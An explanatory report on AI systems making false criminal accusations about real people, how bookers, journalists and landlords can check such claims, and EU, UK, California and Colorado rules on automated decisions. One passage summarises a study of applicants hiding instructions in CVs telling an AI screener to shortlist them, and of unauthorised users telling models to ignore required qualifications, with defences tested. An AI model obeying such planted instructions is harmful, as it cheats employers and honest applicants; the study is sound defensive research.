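Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he was a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and named his home town. A neighbour could easily have taken these true details as confirmation that the answer was about him.

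noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the group filed with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, argues that OpenAI breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A noyb lawyer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said a small warning that the chatbot can make mistakes was not enough. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model, which means training it further to change its answers.

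The Irish authority has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026. Before the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and had then stopped repeating the story about Holmen. No authority has decided whether this change is enough to satisfy the law.

Correcting a model's output is harder than correcting a database record, which a clerk can find, change and check. A language model has no entry for Holmen to correct, and it may have generated the murder story without any similar story in its training data.

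A provider can block answers that contain a person's name, but this also blocks true statements about everyone who shares that name. Fine-tuning can make the false answer less likely, but the model may still produce it in another language or when someone words the question differently. Web search gives the model better material if accurate pages exist. It would not have solved MacIsaac's problem, because the articles behind the false overview were already accurate.

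Confirming that a correction worked is also hard. If a false statement still appears in 1% of answers, someone who asks 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A provider should therefore test many versions of the question after a complaint and repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model.

### What a booker should send before cancelling

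A booker who reads a search overview usually has no legal duty to give notice, but can still send a short message:

"We are checking a search result before your concert on 19 June. On 2 June, a Google search for your name and 'Halifax' returned the attached text, which claims you have a conviction for assault. We have not confirmed this or made a decision. Is it about you? If not, could you send anything that would help us rule it out, such as your middle name or year of birth? You can call me or reply by noon on Thursday. We will not announce anything before then."

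The screenshot matters because the performer may get a different answer to the same search. The booker should send the message privately to the performer or their agent, since copying in the venue or sponsors would spread the accusation. If the concert is tomorrow, the booker can make the same points by phone and keep a note of the call.

If the performer denies the claim, the booker should check the performer's details against the original source. If the performer confirms it, the booker should ask what the court decided and when. If the performer doesn't reply, the booker shouldn't treat that as an admission, because the message may have gone to an old address or the performer may be travelling. The booker then has to decide from the sources, and an overview they don't support is not enough reason to cancel.

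### What a journalist must ask

A journalist should find the original record before asking for comment, because a person told only that AI output describes them as a criminal has little to respond to. The request must contain every damaging claim the article will make about the person, the evidence for each claim, and the details that link that evidence to them. It should also explain what the article is about and give a realistic deadline.

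A request for comment works better when it includes the details of the record: "We intend to report that a court in Halifax convicted you of fraud on 3 May 2019. The record gives your name, an age of 41 and an address in Truro. Is this you, and did you appeal?" Someone who was 28 in 2019 can point out in one line that the age is wrong. "Do you want to comment on your criminal past?" is too vague to let them do that.

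The article should include the substance of any denial, unless the reply leads the journalist to drop the claim. In Canada, asking for the subject's side and reporting it accurately can help a publisher defend itself against a defamation suit. But a request for comment doesn't justify publishing a weak allegation, particularly if the subject had only an hour to answer.

### Delay, safety and tipping off

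Gatekeepers only need to contact applicants they would otherwise reject because of a damaging claim, so they don't have to wait for every applicant to reply. Holding a flat that rents for $1,800 a month for one extra day costs about $60 in rent. The landlord may also lose the next applicant, but can honestly tell that person the flat should be available tomorrow.

Safety can justify acting before the person replies, but the gatekeeper should choose a step that is easy to reverse. Uber had good reason not to let Cornelius carry passengers while it believed she had no licence. It could have suspended her briefly and checked with the licensing authority. Likewise, an employer can keep a new teacher out of the classroom while it checks an alleged conviction, without withdrawing the job offer.

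Warning the person could sometimes do harm. The FCRA lets US government agencies withhold the advance notice and copy of the report in national security investigations if the agency's head finds in writing that giving them would, for example, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. The person normally gets a copy once the investigation ends or the reason for secrecy no longer applies. Banks may also have to keep quiet, because in Britain it can be a crime to reveal that someone has reported a customer for suspected money laundering.

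A concert booker or landlord rarely has a good reason to withhold an allegation from its subject before deciding. If the subject might threaten the accuser, the gatekeeper can describe the allegation without naming the accuser. A journalist who fears that a subject will destroy documents can copy them first, then ask for comment before publication.

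## What the law requires when no person reviews the output

An applicant's reply helps only if somebody reads it, and there may be nobody to do so when software rejects the applicant by itself. The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado have laws for this situation. The laws differ mainly in which decisions they cover and how much a person has to do before a decision stops counting as automated.

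### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- there is a decision about the person;
- the decision is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling; and
- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

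Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. The regulation's preamble gives examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. It doesn't mention renting, but losing a home is surely as serious as being refused a loan.

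The Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the rule even if the applicant never objects. That matters because most rejected applicants don't know that software rejected them. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Landlords and employers are most likely to rely on the contract exception. An employer with 5,000 applications for ten posts can argue that nobody could read them all in time, but a landlord with three applicants for one flat can't. Consent is a weak basis for either, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who must agree or lose the flat has little choice.

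A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment was about this duty.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as political opinions, health and sex life. A company can base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An employer whose software rejected everyone with a Whitebridge warning about "dangerous political content" would find it very hard to meet that test. Article 10 covers criminal convictions and lets private companies process them only where EU or national law allows it. A landlord in the EU may therefore have no right to use a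 conviction, even if a person reads the report.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit information company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

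On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) points out that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score.

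Article 22 can therefore apply to a screening vendor even when a landlord makes the final decision. If landlords nearly always follow its scores, the vendor itself needs a contract, a law or consent to justify them. It usually has no contract with the applicant, but it could argue that the lease with the landlord is enough, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller". Having a letting agent click "approve" on every refusal would not help the vendor, because the refusals would depend just as much on the score.

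### Whether the judgment reaches a written summary

The court ruled on a "probability value" and does not appear to have decided a case about a written summary since. How far its reasoning extends to summaries probably depends on what the summary contains and who supplies it.

Suppose a vendor sends a landlord this summary of an applicant: "Not recommended: fraud conviction, 2019." Like a score, it evaluates the applicant's reliability, and a landlord who receives it will probably reject the applicant. There seems to be no good reason to treat it differently from a score of 12 out of 100.

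The answer is less clear if the vendor writes only "Daniel Reid was convicted of fraud in 2019." The vendor could argue that it reported a fact and left the evaluation to the landlord. It could add that treating a damaging fact as a decision would make every conventional criminal record check a decision too, which the court is very unlikely to have meant. The applicant could reply that a program selected the facts and matched the record to him. The gap in protection is also the same, because the landlord can't explain how the program linked the conviction to the applicant. The applicant has the better argument if landlords refuse almost everyone with such an entry, but a court could reasonably limit the judgment to outputs that evaluate people.

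To prove that landlords draw strongly on a summary, the applicant needs evidence of how they usually act on one. If a letting company refused 196 of the last 200 applicants with a fraud entry, that would resemble the banks' practice, although the court did not set a percentage.

Search overviews are the hardest case to fit under rules on automated decisions. Google doesn't produce them for a particular decision, such as whether a landlord should accept a tenant, and readers use them in different ways. If Ashley MacIsaac's concert had been in the EU, a court would probably not have treated the overview as an automated decision by Google. The council's cancellation probably wouldn't have been an automated decision either, because people with full authority chose to cancel. The rules don't deal well with people who make a real decision without checking anything.

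### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could have treated automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would have helped the landlord with three applicants. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

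Member states began negotiating a compromise in February 2026, when the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. The Council was discussing a second compromise in late April. No amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law, so companies should still follow the existing text.

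### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended use, and many of its duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. It classifies systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. According to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, this classification brings duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Employers that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that they are using it.

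The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. Cooley reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. This regulation is separate from the proposal to change the GDPR, although both come from the Digital Omnibus.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, include an example very close to the products that screening vendors sell. The system combines official records, employment history, social networks and other online information, then gives the employer a risk score, a category or specific alerts. The Commission classifies it as high-risk even though human review is "formally part of the process", because the output heavily influences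 who advances.

The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow tasks. A tool that sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database can qualify, as can one that only confirms whether an applicant is on a professional register. But Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) explains that no system that profiles people can use the exemption. A vendor that calls its product a summarising tool would therefore have to show that the product does not evaluate the applicant's reliability or conduct.

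Performers may also benefit, because McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the guidelines cover freelancers and self-employed people. A system sold to promoters for choosing musicians could therefore be high-risk, but a general search engine is not intended for that purpose. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* does not list private renting as a high-risk area. A tenant-screening tool that assesses creditworthiness could still be high-risk, because the Act treats such assessments as high-risk, but one that only searches for evictions or convictions probably wouldn't be.

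### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain has largely replaced the prohibition with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British employer can now let software reject applicants without showing that this is necessary for a contract, provided it has some other lawful basis for using their data. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

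The employer must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act doesn't require the employer to hear from them before deciding, so the human intervention may come after someone else has the job.

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts. In the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects a reviewer to have the training to understand the system, the authority to change the result, and the relevant data in front of them. The review must come before the company applies the decision.

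The ICO also expects meaningful human involvement in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a letting company reviews one refusal in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. Designing the software or typing in the applicant's details does not count as involvement in the decision either. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness, but the decision still has meaningful human involvement because an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to give a warning.

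The ICO distinguishes making a decision from applying a simple rule that a person has already set. A program that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably only applies the employer's rule. If the employer sets a cut-off score of 40 and software calculates each applicant's score, the software does more than apply that rule, because calculating the score evaluates the applicant. One of the ICO's examples is a lettings platform that analyses people's rental history and behaviour and then automatically refuses some of them.

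These tests are demanding, and many organisations seem not to meet them. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. That fits its earlier finding about employers who thought their tools only supported decisions.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law does not cover job applicants, tenants or performers without an employer. It would matter, for example, to a shop assistant whose employer runs a new AI background check on staff and finds a theft conviction.

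An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) does not define "primarily". It ordinarily means that the output was the main reason, but a manager can easily claim afterwards that other reasons mattered more.

The law partly deals with this through the burden of proof. In a case about these duties, once someone shows that an automated system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the required steps. A cautious employer would therefore corroborate any dismissal that began with an automated flag. This provision refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while most of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from earlier versions that covered it throughout, and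 lawyers may well argue about it.

The employer may not use output from an automated decision system (ADS) if it can't corroborate the output or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. But the reviewer may corroborate the output with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", as well as with personnel files, witness interviews or other supporting information. If the shop assistant's flag came from the court record of someone with the same name, that record will seem to corroborate the flag unless the reviewer compares birth dates, which the law does not specifically require.

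SB 947 also might not cover every written summary. It defines an automated decision system as one that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. A paragraph that ends "high risk of theft" would almost certainly count as simplified output, but a neutral list of news stories might not.

An employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee a separate written notice when announcing the decision. The notice must state that a person corroborated the output, and name a contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions would have given workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data and, for a time, the right to sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors,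 with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is a small sum for a large employer.

### The veto and the arguments over SB 947

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. It would have required notice before an employer used automated systems for employment decisions other than hiring, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification" requirements because he feared they would apply to businesses using even harmless tools.

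Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored both bills, responded by requiring notice only after an employer had used a system for discipline or dismissal (Fisher Phillips, 2026). The bill as introduced also banned tools that predict employees' behaviour, but the final law bans only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it.

The California Hospital Association opposed the bill through a coalition, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026). CDF Labor Law warned in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the duties would add to existing regulations. The final text reduces that overlap by excusing employers who comply with its notice rules from substantially similar rules in other state laws, though not from the state privacy agency's rules. McNerney's office argued in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to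 Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that human oversight was needed to prevent abuses as employers use AI to raise productivity and save money.

Newsom had a point about notices, since few workers would benefit from a letter about scheduling software. But the compromise also removed the warning that could have let an employee correct false data in time, so the shop assistant now gets the notice together with the dismissal.

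### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions give job applicants and tenants more protection. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have to comply by 1 January 2027. These decisions include housing, credit, employment and independent contracting, so the rules could cover a musician's booking. But they apply only to businesses subject to the state's privacy act, mainly those that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or trade in large amounts of personal data, so most small landlords and promoters are exempt.

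A covered business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually offer a way to opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out in some cases, for example if it offers an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

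### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed the first US law to place broad duties on developers and users of high-risk AI, but repealed it before it took effect. It would have required risk programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the law would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state. Holland & Knight (2026) also mention federal opposition, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit.

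Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. The law relies mainly on telling people what happened and letting them ask for a review.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on jobs, home leases and purchases, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A job counts only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so the law doesn't cover most concert bookings. The law applies when an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This covers a manager who reads a score and then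 decides, as well as software that decides alone.

Before using such a system, an employer or landlord must give notice, which can be a prominent public posting. After an adverse outcome, the employer or landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain how to get more information. The person can then ask to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

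Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is the most useful of these legal tests for catching a mistaken merge. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must not default to the system's output, and must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For a conviction, that should mean the court record. But the definition mainly governs reconsideration after a refusal, and does not require the landlord to check the record before refusing.

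The law also exempts using a tool to summarise information "for human review" if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A vendor could claim that "convicted of burglary" is only a summary, but an applicant linked to another man's conviction could reply that the link was an inference. The exemption does not require the review to be meaningful, so a landlord who reads only the summary might qualify. The exemption does not apply if nobody reads the summary.

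The law does not cover general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms prohibit that use. An employer who sets up a chatbot to rank applicants probably loses this exemption, because the employer intends it for such decisions. An employer who types in a single name could argue that the exemption still applies.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little enforcement planned, many applicants will probably depend on companies complying voluntarily.

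### Four decisions under each law

The table applies when an AI output determines the result, nobody checks that output, and the company falls within the law's territorial scope. The results are a platform dropping a performer, a letting company refusing a tenant, an employer rejecting an applicant, and a website automatically publishing an accusation.

The law is least settled for publishing. The ICO says damage to a reputation can be a significant effect, but it is debatable whether automatic publication is a "decision" about the person. The GDPR also requires EU countries to provide exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect freedom of expression. The AI Act separately requires publishers to disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

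| Law | Cancelled concert | Refused tenancy | Rejected applicant | Published accusation | Does merely clicking "approve" avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Covered if the loss is serious | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | No, a token approval is not real involvement |
| EU: AI Act's high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 | Covered if the tool is intended for choosing performers | Covered if the tool assesses creditworthiness | Covered | Not covered | No, they apply even with human review |
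| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Covered if the loss is serious | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | No, involvement must be meaningful |
| California: SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No, for dismissals and discipline a person must corroborate the output |
| California: privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Covered if the business is large enough | Covered if the business is large enough | Covered if the business is large enough | Not covered | No, the reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information |
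| Colorado: SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Usually not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | No, the output still influences the decision |

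## Choosing safeguards for decisions that no person reviews

Lawmakers in Europe, Britain, California and Colorado have mostly responded to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part, explain the result or reconsider it. A legislator or company could also forbid the automation, let software approve applicants but not refuse them, or make the software stop when it can't confirm whom a record is about. Other options are to give applicants a chance to reply, require logs for auditors, or set an accuracy standard and let the vendor decide how to meet it. These options differ greatly in how many innocent people they protect.

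### One filter and 10,000 applicants

Suppose a letting platform receives 10,000 applications, and 200 of the applicants have a disqualifying record. Its software writes an AI summary of each applicant and refuses anyone whose summary contains such a record. It correctly refuses 95% of the 200 (190 people) and wrongly refuses 3% of the other 9,800 (294 people). These figures are invented.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software is right about 97% of applicants. Yet 294 of its 484 refusals, or 61%, are wrong, because applicants without a disqualifying record far outnumber those with one. If only 20 applicants had such a record, 94% of the refusals would be wrong.

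The table uses assumed rates: a reviewer overturns half of the false flags, an identity rule removes two thirds of them, and giving applicants a chance to reply clears 80%. The identity rule withholds a record unless its identifying details match the applicant's.

| Safeguard | Innocent applicants refused | Who should bear the duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | – |
| Ban on automated refusals | Depends on what replaces them | Gatekeeper, backed by the provider's terms |
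| Human review of refusals | 147 | Gatekeeper, with sources from the vendor |
| Identity rule | 98 | Vendor, or provider if there is no vendor |
| Chance to reply before refusal | 59 | Gatekeeper |
| Identity rule, then chance to reply | About 20 | Vendor and gatekeeper |
| Logs and sampled audits | 294 at first | Vendor and gatekeeper |
| Accuracy duty, method left free | Depends on the standard | Vendor |

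None of these safeguards finds the 10 people the software missed, and each can wrongly clear some of the 190 it caught. A reviewer who overturned 5% of the correct flags would clear about 10 people. Suppose instead that the identity rule withholds 10% of the correct records because they lack a birth date, and that 5% of the remaining people with real records are wrongly cleared after they reply. The platform would then accept 38 people with disqualifying records instead of 10, while 274 fewer innocent applicants would lose a home.

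That trade-off seems good for most flat rentals. It may not be for a job working with children, but the employer can then order an official check on the roughly 215 people whose records the identity rule withheld.

The order of the safeguards depends on what causes the false flags. An identity rule catches mistaken merges but doesn't help a tenant whose summary leaves out an acquittal. A rule that catches 90% of merges will catch more false flags than the reviewer in the table only if merges cause more than 56% of them. That share is plausible, since most of the reports First Advantage revised after disputes involved complaints about someone else's record. At a vendor with poor data on court outcomes, missing outcomes could cause most of the false flags instead.

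The chance to reply works best of any single safeguard here, but only if people see the message in time and someone checks their answers. If replies cleared 40% of the false flags instead of 80%, 176 people would still be wrongly refused, more than with the reviewer. The figure of 20 is right only if the 98 people left after the identity rule are as easy to clear as everyone else. They may be harder, because the rule has already removed the obvious mismatches, and some will share a birth date with the offender, as Richard Williams did. If replies cleared only half of them, 49 would still be wrongly refused the flat.

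### Forbidding automation or requiring a person

A ban removes the automated refusals, but the platform still has to choose tenants. If staff spent five minutes on each application, they would need about 833 hours and would also make mistakes. A ban makes more sense when the decision can wait and the harm is hard to undo. Automatically publishing an AI-written claim that a named person has committed a crime is a good candidate for a ban.

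Requiring human review is less drastic, but the table's figure of 147 people wrongly refused assumes a reviewer who opens the sources and can overrule the software. A nominal reviewer who overturned only 5% of the false flags would leave 279 people wrongly refused.

Two large AI providers have moved from the first option towards the second. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from "making automated decisions about the employability of individuals" or their eligibility for housing. An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also banned automated decisions on employment and housing, with no exception for human supervision. Both companies now allow such uses if a person is involved.

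### What providers now require of customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. It classes "approving, denying, or ranking a rental or purchase application" as high-risk, along with "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" for jobs. A qualified person with authority to change the AI's recommendation "must meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the person being assessed that AI was used.

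These requirements exclude "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation. They may therefore not apply to a landlord who asks Anthropic's chatbot to summarise an applicant's history and then decides alone, even if the summary describes the wrong person and the landlord never opens a source.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing and employment. A copy from November 2025 had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new text covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps", which should include an AI agent that submits a rejection through a letting company's software. But the policies don't define human review or require customers to tell applicants about the AI.

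OpenAI also forbids customers to rate or categorise people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Read literally, this rule would prohibit many character scores even if a person reviewed them. OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some of its restrictions.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits "automated decisions that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision". It gives employment and housing as examples, and it applies only to products that refer to it. Google wrote in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement. Either Google already allowed supervised decisions before the rewrite, or the rewrite changed more than Google said.

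All three policies govern what customers do. They would not have stopped Google from showing its own false overview about Ashley MacIsaac.

### Whether providers enforce these rules

There is little public evidence of how AI companies enforce their acceptable-use policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that all 13 AI companies it assessed disclosed which uses they prohibit. Only Anthropic met all five of the index's criteria for acceptable-use policies, one of which is publishing enforcement statistics.

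Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers many kinds of violation, including breaches of its rules on supported regions, so it doesn't show whether the company has ever stopped a landlord from refusing tenants automatically. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found moderate progress among the leading ones in reporting incidents and policy violations, and limited progress among the rest. It concluded that the prevalence of misuse "remains unknown", except for child sexual abuse material.

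Even a diligent provider would struggle to enforce a rule on human review. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. These checks might detect a request to rank 50 tenants, but they can't show whether someone at the letting office later opened the court records.

Some developers publish open-weight models, which a vendor can download and run on its own servers. The developer then cannot see how the vendor uses the model. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) analysed the licences of 1.7 million models and concluded that tools for tracking compliance with such licences are "urgently needed".

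### Letting software approve but not refuse

On the letting platform, this design would approve 9,516 applicants automatically and send the other 484 to a person. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 242 hours. Google's policy is similar, because it requires supervision only for decisions that harm someone.

The design works best when each applicant passes or fails independently, as in a licence check. When three people want one flat, approving one means refusing the other two. Anthropic's rule seems sensible. It lets customers skip human review for some wholly favourable decisions on insurance claims, health care and public benefits, but not on jobs or housing.

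Automatic approval also gives applicants a reason to manipulate the software. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the AI to shortlist them, and it will go unnoticed if no one reads approved applications. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested defences against hidden instructions and against staff who exceed their authority, using four open-weight models and 210 artificial CVs written for 14 jobs in India.

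Their defence is a layer of controls around the model. The hiring software, which has already identified the user, gives the model a list of what that user may do. For example, a recruiter may ask for an assessment, but only certain staff may waive a requirement. If the recruiter types "I am the administrator", the model should treat this as an unproven claim. The layer also marks text from users or applicants, for instance by replacing every space with a symbol, so that the model can distinguish it from the employer's instructions.

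In tests with 56 of the CVs, an unauthorised user told the models to ignore a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. Without the layer, the models obeyed 65% of the time. Permission rules cut this to 6%, and marking the request reduced it further, to about 1%. Three of the four models still followed every authorised request, so they were not simply refusing everything.

Roy and colleagues report that defences cut the rate at which models obeyed instructions hidden in CVs from about 96% to below 6%, but the defences worked much better on some models than on others. A simple warning stopped GPT-OSS-120B from obeying, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying despite a warning and marked text. A vendor therefore can't rely on the figure of below 6% unless it has tested its own model.

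The models also made poor decisions when nobody was trying to manipulate them. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. Two models picked the stronger of two candidates less than half the time when that candidate appeared first. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions varied by model, from 53 to 73 out of 100, so a platform that changes models without changing its cut-off could refuse many more people.

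The attacks were scripted, and a determined applicant would adapt. No recruiters took part, and the tests did not check whether a record belonged to the right person. The layer also can't stop an authorised manager from giving a discriminatory order.

### Stopping when identity or sourcing is weak

An identity rule applies before anyone reads the accusation, which makes automation bias less likely. If the details in the source don't match the applicant's, the application continues as if the record had not been found, or goes to someone who can investigate.

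A safeguard must be able to stop the process. In the bank-screening system that Chernakov and colleagues built, a low identity score can soften the final verdict on a customer, but the system still gives one. A cautious system would give no verdict if it couldn't tie any of the pages to the customer.

The same approach can cover weak sourcing. Software could withhold a court case that has no recorded outcome, or a claim that rests on one anonymous post. This would have helped Andre Grant, whose record was correctly matched to him but omitted the dismissal. It would also hide some true cases, so the vendor should try to find the outcome first.

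When someone uses an ordinary search engine, only the provider can apply the rule before the accusation appears. The rule would also block some accurate overviews about convicted politicians, but the news reports would still be in the search results.

### Giving people notice and hearing their reply

Applicants must have a chance to reply before they are refused, as the example of Thomas Bell's lost flat showed. If the platform refused all 484 flagged applicants and then invited appeals, the 294 who were innocent would immediately lose their place in the queue.

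Someone has to read the replies, so this design restores human review for a small share of the applications. The platform would contact 484 people without an identity rule, and about 269 with a rule that also withheld 10% of the correct records. Software could handle the simplest replies by comparing a birth date with the court record, but a person should handle anything it can't resolve.

Contacting people before refusing them is a weaker safeguard for those who don't reply. Some will have struggled with the language or taken the message for a scam, so the platform should try a second way of contacting them before it refuses them.

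### Logs, audits and a duty of accuracy

A log doesn't prevent a wrong refusal at the time, but auditors can use it to find out quickly that a system is bad. If an auditor checked 50 random refusals from the platform, about 30 would be wrong. Sampling the approvals would reveal much less, because a sample of 300 would have only about a 27% chance of including any of the 10 people the software missed. Auditors therefore need invented test cases to look for omissions.

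The log must include the original documents as well as the model's explanation. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which someone tried to reverse the model's ordinary decision. The attempt worked in 93 cases, and in all of them the model's justification had a new fault, such as stating that the candidate met a requirement when the CV showed otherwise. Only 8 of the other 2,098 cases had such a fault. An auditor who compared the explanations with the CVs could in principle have caught all 93, but one who read only the explanations might have missed many.

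Audits also need to cover the exact model the employer uses. In a test with names associated with ethnic groups in the United States, Roy and colleagues found 29 statistically significant differences between groups for Nemotron and none for the other three models, though they describe bias linked to names as slight or absent in all four.

An accuracy duty, like the one in the FCRA, lets a vendor choose the cheapest method that works, but it is hard to decide what to measure. The platform's software would meet a standard of 95% overall accuracy even though most of its refusals are wrong. A limit on the share of refusals that are wrong would be better. With 190 correct flags, a 5% limit would allow 10 false ones, or about 0.1% of innocent applicants instead of 3%.

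A vendor could meet such a limit by withholding almost everything, so it should also report the share of real records it finds. The duty suits screening vendors better than providers of general chatbots, who rarely learn which of their answers led to someone being denied housing.

### Dividing the duties

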